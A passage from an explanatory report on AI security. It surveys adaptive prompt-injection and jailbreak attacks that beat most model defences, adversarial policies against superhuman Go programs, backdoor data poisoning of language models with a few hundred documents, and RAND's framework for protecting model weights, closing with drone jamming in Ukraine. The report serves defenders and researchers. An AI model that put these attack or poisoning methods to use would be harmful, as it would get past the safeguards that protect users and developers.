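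In the automated attacks, a program proposes an attack and uses the defended system's response to improve its next attempt. In most of the prompt-injection tests, the program had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios, set in a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, chat and travel. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could beat a defence, not how much it would cost.

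The table shows their results for two models. The number of attempts is the median in scenarios where the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (wording) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
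| Prompt Sandwiching (wording) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack beat the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. A company that tested only with the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. GPT-5 Mini with no defence was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence except PIGuard, which nearly halved the work Gemini got done. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

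Training a model on known attacks, as MetaSecAlign does, did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time in the simulated workplace, but the adaptive attack raised that to 96%. The model had apparently learned to resist the attacks it was trained on but not attacks in general.

People did better than the programs. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many contestants could try each scenario and the program had only one run at it. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

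Nasr and colleagues did not test designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions can't add a step to the plan. They left these designs out because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They also note that the designs suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. Their result is therefore strong evidence against defences that ask a model to recognise an attack, but no evidence against those that restrict what a deceived model can do.

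### Tests in 2026

Later tests have also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gap is not always as wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

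Adaptive testing has become more common. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls it a prerequisite for credible claims about the safety of language models, and some developers now publish an adaptive test with their defence. *MINE* (2026), for example, presents a filter for hidden instructions and tests it against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The attacker succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. These are good results if they hold up, but the developers designed the attack themselves, as did the developers of the thirteen defences Tramèr examined.

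A defence's score also depends on who attacks it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models against a series of increasingly capable attackers, and every improvement in the attacker lowered the defenders' scores. The most resistant model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which was also the strongest attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 attempts, but only 66% at the largest budget. The attacker also did better when it kept a database of strategies that had worked earlier. A defence can therefore become weaker even if its owner changes nothing, as a four-letter password did when computers became faster.

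Jailbreak results vary widely between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as "universal" if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It reports finding many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some developers have evidently made these jailbreaks much harder to find. But a failed search shows only the minimum effort an attacker would need using the same methods, and an attacker with a better method might need less.

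The meaning of "universal" also varies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of Anthropic's filters in which a universal jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all eight harmful questions in a set. Each answer had to score at least half as well as an unprotected model's. A method that worked on seven of the eight would fail this standard but might pass the leaderboard's. Filters of this kind can also be attacked. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports weaknesses in deployed safeguards, and Anthropic reproduced the attack and suggested ways to resist it.

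In one long adaptive test, the only defence that held completely was a check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that tried to make models reveal secrets and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while the code check let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

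If those 15,000 attacks were a fair sample of future ones, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.02%. But a cleverer attacker's attempts may not resemble the sample. The task also suited the defence, because a company knows its own secrets and can tell a program what to look for. It can't write a similar rule to recognise every email an agent shouldn't send.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

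Some developers may hope that models will resist attack once they become good enough at their work. The board game Go is a favourable test of this because programs play it far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs train against an opponent by playing themselves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it leads KataGo into serious blunders. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of the games. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without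 a computer's help.

Wang and colleagues had first found a simpler trick. They blocked it with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which found the more serious weakness. KataGo's developer then added examples of that weakness to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two of their own. For the first, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker to find a new way to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to stop it. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type had caused the weakness.

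| Repair | Losses to earlier attackers | Losses to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack added to training | none | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | a few per cent | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the programs searched for different lengths of time before moving. Longer search often helped the defending programs. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program that had been through nine rounds, but only 4% when that program searched eight times as many positions. Another attacker still won 42% of its games when the number of positions searched was increased another 16-fold.

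The first repair stopped the original attack entirely, but retraining the attacker to get round it took only 8% of the computing spent on the repair. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. KataGo learned to avoid particular versions, whereas a human player can learn to avoid the whole family from a short explanation. In the nine rounds, finding attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. The defender has to search for as many weaknesses as possible, while the attacker can stop at the first one that works.

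These experiments show that a program can be strong in normal play and still have a glaring weakness, even in a narrow game. They don't rule out that skill helps, and Gemini 4 Argon's resistance suggests it may help language models somewhat. The Go attackers could also play as often as they liked against a program that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence that learns while under attack might do better.

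### Hidden triggers

In data poisoning, the opponent tampers with the training data before the model is finished. They might plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to notice the backdoor.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. These documents were meant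 to teach the model to produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Controlling 0.1% of the data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

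Souly and colleagues found the same pattern at a later stage of training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoned examples taught the model to comply when the trigger was present. Whether this worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues' results leave open whether an attacker could do much harm this way. They did not test whether a trigger planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger. They also tested only simple behaviours, and an attacker who wanted an agent to steal files in particular circumstances might need many more documents. The study covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, and today's largest are much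 bigger, so Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, go beyond the evidence in taking it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards by referring to that text. If this account is right, one person with no special access carried out the attack.

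Poisoning does give the defender one advantage because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose his documents first and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. But inspection is hard when the poisoned documents are so rare. If the 13-billion-parameter model's data consisted of documents of about 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million of them, and someone who read 100,000 at random would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Developers therefore need automatic filters, and an opponent who learns how the filters work can write documents that pass. Banerjee and Aarne recommend four layers of protection, all of which they consider underdeveloped: securing the computers used in training, checking the data, examining the finished model and monitoring what it does in use.

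### What a beaten defence is still worth

Defenders can object that these tests give the attacker unrealistic access. The program in Nasr's study had access to a filter's confidence score after each attempt, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. A criminal who plants text on a web page usually can't see what a stranger's agent does with it. Most companies also wouldn't let one customer make 800 obvious attempts.

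The objection has some force, but it is weaker where the opponent can practise elsewhere. An opponent can often buy the same product and attack their own account until something works. The Go attack also worked on programs it had not been trained against. Attackers also do not always need detailed knowledge of the defence. On one model, the search program beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, and in 95% when given its design.

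A defence that eventually fails may still make each attempt less likely to succeed. In one challenge in the competition, 11.1% of people's attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked without a defence and 0.4% worked against MELON. If each failed attempt carried a 5% chance that the company would notice and permanently shut the attacker out, MELON would cut the attacker's chance of ever succeeding from about 71% to 7%. A test that records only whether anyone gets through would count the system as broken with or without MELON.

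But that is the most favourable example. MELON gave no benefit on one version of GPT-5, and contestants did better against some filters than against no filter. They didn't know which challenges had a defence, so chance and differences in who tried each one probably explain part of these results, including the favourable one. Many contestants were also beginners, and experts would succeed more often.

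Similar filters can fail together, as redundant models can. Nasr and colleagues got past several at once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore recommends combining unrelated signals, including some that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. Even combined defences would have gaps. Chu sorted published work on AI agents into 28 categories, by which part of the agent is attacked and how long the attack takes to act. Seven categories had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

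The firm choosing between two designs knew how much hardening would reduce a state's chance of a breach. For a chatbot's filter, the reduction would depend on how many attempts the state made and how good the state's own models were. If a defence can be broken by a day's work on a cluster of rented processors, Nasr and colleagues would not call it secure in the way a cipher is. It may stop an opportunist, and they recommend filters for that purpose, but a state could easily afford the attack.

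Limits on what the system may do, such as the cap on the shop agent's refunds, are more promising against a strong opponent, because they don't require anyone to recognise the attack. But designers have to enforce more complicated limits with software, which attackers can also study. Designers also sometimes ask the user to approve an action, and the attacker can try to deceive the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test in which the attacker knows the limits and targets both the software and the user. According to the paper, nobody knew as of June 2026 whether such defences would hold against a strong attack of this kind.

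## What it takes to keep a state from stealing model weights

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the owner can't recall the copy, so nothing limits the loss the way a cap on refunds limits what someone can take by hijacking a shop's agent. The thief also avoids most of the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also sets out what a company would have to do to stop thieves of different strengths, up to the most capable states.

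### Five grades of attacker

The researchers grade attacks by their *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | A criminal gang, or an employee with access |
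| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | A leading state's ordinary operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A leading state's top priority |

The same state can fall into two of these grades. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At full budget, 100 of these operations would cost $1 billion, as much as one OC5 operation. A company that expects a state to attack therefore also has to judge how badly that state wants its model. An AI developer needs separate estimates for a routine operation and a top-priority one, whereas the firm choosing between a light and a hardened design needed only one *q*.

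The budgets also understate what a state can do, because it reuses tools it has already paid for. If a secret flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to find and the state uses it in ten operations, each use costs $50,000.

RAND lists 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff, planting a job candidate, picking up stray radio signals from equipment and seizing the building by force. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to rate how feasible each vector is for each grade of attacker. It rated eight as feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company could stop every criminal gang and still have no protection against those eight vectors.

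The experts agreed much less about the top two grades than about the others. Many with a national security background told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The ratings are therefore least reliable for state attackers.

### Five grades of protection

Each of RAND's *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, should stop the attacker grade of the same number. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

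| Level | Some of the additions | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multi-factor login, regular updates, basic staff training | – |
| SL2 | Weights only on guarded servers, outside reviews of security | – |
| SL3 | Access only through software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors | 4 |
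| SL5 | A completely isolated network, very strict limits on who supplies hardware and software | 8 |

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer of security, independently of the others. The chance of getting through two layers is 25%, through four about 6%, and through eight about 0.4%. But if one administrator's account opens six of the eight, anyone who bribes that administrator faces only the other two. An attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server would bypass all eight.

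RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and it defines the level cautiously. Systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system would ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. With experts so divided, a company that paid for SL5 could not calculate how much safety it had bought the way a cryptographer could.

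### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. In March 2026 it published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips.

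Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating its own AI research, whose best model would be worth more for inventing the next one than for selling to customers. This matters because their network is isolated, so customers couldn't reach a model on it over the internet. RAND had made an exception for models in commercial use and called for more research on how to protect those at SL5. If a company also keeps a copy of the model on connected servers to sell it online, a thief will go after that copy.

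The isolated network contains *weight enclaves*, even more restricted areas that hold the weights and the machines that use them directly. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may program interactively. Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider network, so researchers can still try things quickly.

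Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. The limit should make it impractical to send out the weights even if the thief has beaten every other defence and nobody has noticed. The draft gives no figure, but at one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take about 12 days to send. The table shows this time alongside the number of AI agents that could send everything they write through the same link, assuming each writes 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token.

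| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Agents whose full output fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 4 months | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3 years | 50 |

A company can serve more agents over the same link by processing their output inside the enclave first. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If that reasoning makes up nine tenths of the text, the remaining output of 500 agents fits within the lowest limit.

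A thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can round each weight so that it takes up a quarter of the space, which cuts the theft from three years to about nine and a half months. If the company keeps the same model in five enclaves and the thief has broken into them all, he can take a fifth from each and finish in under eight months. The company therefore has to base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing and apply it to all its sites combined. However, a thief who can use only a tenth of the link without being noticed needs ten times as long, and by then the model may be obsolete.

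RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. The limits hamper the company more than a longer encryption key would, because a link that is ten times slower for the thief is also ten times slower for the company. But they share the main strength of the code check that survived 15,000 attacks, which is that they work even if no one recognises the attack. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, which is one reason the draft includes guarded rooms.

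The wider network can link offices and data centres in different cities. Every link between them must pass through two successive encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product isn't enough to expose the traffic. The enclaves must not connect directly to one another, and large transfers between them must be carried on encrypted disks. This may rule out training one model across several sites. As a speculative workaround, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day.

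The weights are exposed while an *accelerator*, the kind of chip that runs AI models, is calculating with them. The draft would confine that exposure to the chip. The chip would receive encrypted data, decrypt them internally, and encrypt the results before sending them out, so an attacker who controlled the host computer would see only encrypted data. Today's chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's main processor to keep their memory private, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their products resist physical attack. Even with better chips, an attacker might leak data by running permitted operations in an order that nobody intended. Chipmakers have to build in such protections before they finalise a design, so buyers have to ask for them years in advance.

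The rooms follow American government rules for places that handle the most sensitive intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals, double doors that let people in one at a time, no wireless devices and, as far as safety rules allow, no windows. At least two authorised people must always be present.

### What the draft leaves open

Anyone who enters those rooms without an escort needs the highest of five grades of vetting. Applicants fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and for the top two grades the company also interviews them and their references. It screens people with the highest grade again every 13 months. But a private company can't lawfully consult secret intelligence about who is working for whom. Thiergart and colleagues consider these checks the strongest feasible without the government, and they leave open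 whether they are enough.

They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect hostile data. A disconnected laboratory still has to bring in training text and code from outside, some of which may contain the poisoned documents or hidden instructions described above. Under the draft, all of it goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it and people review only the items that the software flags or can't classify. A document that the software classifies as harmless can therefore get in without anyone reading it. The draft concedes that the best current detectors would not stop a sophisticated opponent, which fits the results of the adaptive tests.

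A third open question is whether long-distance links can be made safe from a state, even with several encryption devices. Smaller questions include how to set the bandwidth limit, whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring of staff, and whether a company's own security chief should certify its buildings. The draft is a plan with no results from a working network, and its writers expect to change it considerably.

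### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Bandwidth limits protect weights because weights are so large. But a good idea for training a model may fit on one page, which would leave the enclave in a third of a second at 10 kilobytes a second. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of insights could train models as though it had nearly three times as many chips.

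A thief can use a stolen model immediately. Using a stolen technique requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can also apply the technique to every later model. States and large companies are therefore best placed to benefit from stolen techniques, though a weaker thief could sell the techniques to them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting an employee to talk too freely. Twenty experts judged that even an amateur could carry out some of the 44, such as using exposed passwords or getting leaks from former employees. With so few experts, the ratings are rough, but it is hard to dispute that some attacks take little skill, since an engineer who leaves after two years of work on a model takes what he knows with him.

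The report sets out five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, each of which adds to the weight protections at the same level. The first two are mostly good practice, such as sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3 the company formally divides its research into compartments and bans personal devices from AI work. At ISL4 it also adds noise to the windows, requires staff to report personal relationships, and plants false documents to identify leakers. At ISL5 it bans remote work on the protected ideas, restricts travel, may house some staff on site, and lets no one belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so this last rule could prevent some discoveries.

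A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Some ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else has them too, so the burden of strict secrecy would outweigh the benefit. The Defense Science Board's advice to give a few essential things the strongest protection is harder to follow, because an idea's value has little to do with how easy it is to guard. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, was simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party.

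### What AI companies aim for

In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, voluntary policies that tie a model's safeguards to how dangerous its abilities are. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Outsiders could therefore tell which attackers a company had in mind, but not whether it was ready for them.

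In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have begun SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies, and they may have improved since. If she was right, most could stop a capable hacker looking for easy targets but were not yet ready for a criminal gang or a dishonest employee, let alone a state.

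Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. Helping to create the option of SL5 also does not commit a company to using it.

A company's stated security target is informative only if it names the opponents it excludes. Insiders are the most important case. RAND puts a disgruntled employee in OC3, but a state that recruits that employee can give him tools, money and instructions, and the operation may then belong in OC4 or OC5. Two companies could both claim protection against insiders when only one has prepared for insiders backed by a state. Customers and governments should also ask whether the target covers the servers that run the public product or only the laboratory, and whether anyone outside the company has tested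 it.

### The cost to research

Thiergart warned in her talk that the government's usual methods would not suit AI companies. She considered American security clearances too slow and strict compartmentalization too costly, and said few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The companies also could not replace the many technical staff who are foreign citizens.

In a hypothetical example, a company is a year ahead of its rival, and strict security slows its research by 20%. After a year, its lead has shrunk to 9.6 months. If there is still a 10% chance of a theft that wipes out the lead, the company's expected lead is about 8.6 months. Without the extra security, it would still be 12 months ahead unless someone stole the model. Security therefore preserves more of the lead only if the chance of theft without it is above 28%. If the slowdown were 5%, the threshold would be about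 15%.

Better tools can reduce the slowdown. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. But RAND's researchers point out that the number matters less if staff can use a model through software that prevents copying. The SL5 draft takes a similar approach by keeping most experiments outside the enclaves.

The example also counts only the company's lead. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would bear most of the loss, so the company has little commercial reason to pay to prevent it. This is one argument for government involvement.

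### The case for government help

Private companies also lack some of what SL5 requires. The American government has better information for vetting staff, encryption devices certified for its most secret communications, and a programme of trusted chip suppliers open only to its contractors. RAND concluded that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to implement all of SL5.

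*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of improving AI companies' security, drawing on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Congress could make standards compulsory for the riskiest models, the government could buy AI only from companies that meet its requirements, the industry could certify its own members, or government and industry could cooperate voluntarily. Mitch and colleagues think compulsory standards are the most likely to protect against states but would also burden companies most. They think voluntary cooperation would impose no burden but produce uneven results. Because these regimes don't exist yet, the judgements are more a guide to the trade-offs than a forecast.

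The case for voluntary government help is stronger than the case for compulsion. Companies could use government vetting and have government teams test their defences without any new law. Compulsion makes more sense if a theft could do catastrophic harm to the public.

Government involvement has its own risks. Officials who decide which researchers may see a model gain influence over the company, and some companies may have reason to fear their own government's spies. Officials also cannot promise success, since several US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches.

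### Whether a state needs to steal the weights

Protecting weights from states is worth the expense only if states can't get equally good models without stealing them. RAND accepts that there is no value in a developer guarding its own copies of weights it has published. Guarding a secret model would also have almost no value if anyone could download one just as good. But if open models are a year behind, a thief still gains a year, and a secure site can protect each new model in turn.

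RAND counts distillation among the 38 attack vectors, but distillation requires access to the model's answers. The companies accused of distilling Claude could collect its answers because Anthropic sells access to it. They couldn't do the same with a model that its developer uses only internally, such as the automated researcher that Thiergart and colleagues want to protect. The draft also treats such a model's outputs as secrets, because a spy who collected enough of them could distill the model. The objection is therefore weaker for the models that would justify SL5 than for those already on sale.

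Thiergart also argued that security would still matter if China caught up and published its models. She reasoned that if two countries were equally advanced in AI and AI had begun to speed up AI research, each would have more reason to sabotage the other, and a few lost weeks might decide the outcome. That last claim is speculative, and she gave no evidence for how fast such a race would be. But her conclusion holds without it, because a developer that publishes its weights still has to stop a saboteur from altering the next model during training. Much of the SL5 draft, including signed code, vetted staff and screened data, would help with that too.

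## How military AI fares under jamming, deception and corrupted data

In war, an opponent can defeat an AI system by jamming the radio link to a drone, putting a dummy tank in front of its camera, or planting a false document where an analyst's software will find it. None of these methods requires copying the system's weights or altering its training. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor communications or none. Companies that sell military technology supported his report, but the experience of both armies in Ukraine backs up his advice.

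### Jamming in Ukraine

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are *first-person view* (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. An ordinary FPV drone has one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and a pilot who loses either link will probably lose the drone.

In *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone battalion, call sign Yas, said in an interview that whenever the Russians learned to jam one control channel, they quickly spread the method through their army. The Ukrainians moved to other frequencies until the Russians learned to jam those too, and the same thing happened with the video link. Yas attributed Russia's strength more to the number of its jammers than to their quality.

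Russia was the first to get round jamming. In the spring of 2024 it began flying drones on fibre-optic cables, an approach Ukraine at first thought unnecessary, according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*. The cable is thinner than fishing line and unwinds behind the drone, carrying both commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect.

Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, describes the first large-scale use of fibre-optic drones. Ukrainian troops had crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and depended on a single supply route. Russia used the drones to watch the route and hit trucks, troop carriers and some American-made tanks. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio that Sutea calls unprecedented, and withdrew in March 2025. The drones explain only part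 of this, since relying on one supply route left the Ukrainian troops vulnerable to any weapon that could reach it.

Ukraine then copied the idea and approved more than 80 designs of its own within months. By May 2025 Yas's battalion had used cables of up to 15 kilometres, and he knew of Russian drones that could fly 30. By February 2026 one Ukrainian unit had a model that reached about 40 kilometres, and a manufacturer claims 50 in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*. Deliveries up to late April also ran at about three times the previous year's pace, based on the figure in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

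Yas also estimated that fibre-optic drones had about a 50% chance of reaching their targets, and said that the chance for radio drones could fall to 30%. These are one commander's estimates, and he used the 50% figure for both reaching a target and striking it. That figure also covers only drones in full working order, and many were not, because some early manufacturers resold Chinese parts without understanding them. Jamming is only part of the reason for the 30% figure, since Ukrainian units also crowded the same frequencies and interfered with one another.

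His figures can still help a buyer compare fibre-optic and radio drones. A fibre-optic drone with a range of 10 kilometres cost about $1,200, so at a 50% success rate each arrival cost $2,400. At an assumed price of $500 and a 30% success rate, each radio drone arrival cost about $1,670. On these figures, the radio drone was the better buy unless jamming pushed its success rate below about 21%. An army that owns both can save its fibre-optic drones for places where jamming is heavy.

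Fewer than 5% of the battalion's drones used cables. Yas attributed this to a two-to-three-month waiting list for good ones rather than the price. A year later, StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) put the share at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, without giving a source.

The cables on fibre-optic drones can tear, and a pilot who handles the drone badly may lose control of it or set off its explosive. An opponent who can't jam the drone can still shoot it down with a shotgun, put up a physical barrier or go after the pilot. In early 2026 Russian forces were hunting Ukrainian drone operators and leaving fibre-optic drones in ambush beside supply routes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Sutea expects methods that work now to stop working soon. Ukraine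 copes by keeping engineers close to the fighting. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a drone unit's workshop where engineers worked directly with private developers and constantly refined both cable and radio control.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

A drone can also fly through jamming if it no longer needs its pilot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one that locks on to a target, then flies to the locked point without further commands. This is useful because armies often place jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link to the pilot is most likely to fail in the last stretch.

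The same article links to a Forbes report that cites a claimed 80% hit rate for Ukrainian AI drones but rates human pilots higher. This figure can't be compared with Yas's 50% without knowing whether each counts all drones or only those that got close enough to lock on. If 60% of the drones get close enough to lock on, and 80% of those hit, the overall hit rate is 48%.

The best-documented answer to jamming in Ukraine is the fibre-optic drone, which needs no AI because a person flies it all the way to its target. The war is good evidence of how quickly a capable opponent adapts, but weaker evidence of how well AI performs once a drone loses its link to its operator.

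Drones can also navigate without outside help. Kunertova (2026) explains in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that some drones find their position by comparing pictures from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images, so they keep working when an enemy jams satellite navigation. But the software has to run on a small, low-power processor, and the drone can't rely on a larger model at headquarters.

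Putting a model on every drone makes the drones less vulnerable to jamming but can make them easier to deceive. Some drones land without exploding, so the enemy will sooner or later have copies of the model, much as Kerckhoffs expected an enemy to capture code tables. If enemy engineers can get the model off the chip, they can test as many disguises on it as they like until one works. An army that keeps its models at headquarters avoids this risk, but its drones then depend on the link to headquarters.

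The opponent can also attack the hardware. A high-power microwave weapon can disable a drone's electronics even if the drone has no radio link. Kunertova notes that these weapons cost little per shot but have a short range and need a lot of power.

### Decoys and disguises

Decoys work well against people. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. This is field evidence about an army's judgement, and it doesn't show whether decoys would fool image-recognition software.

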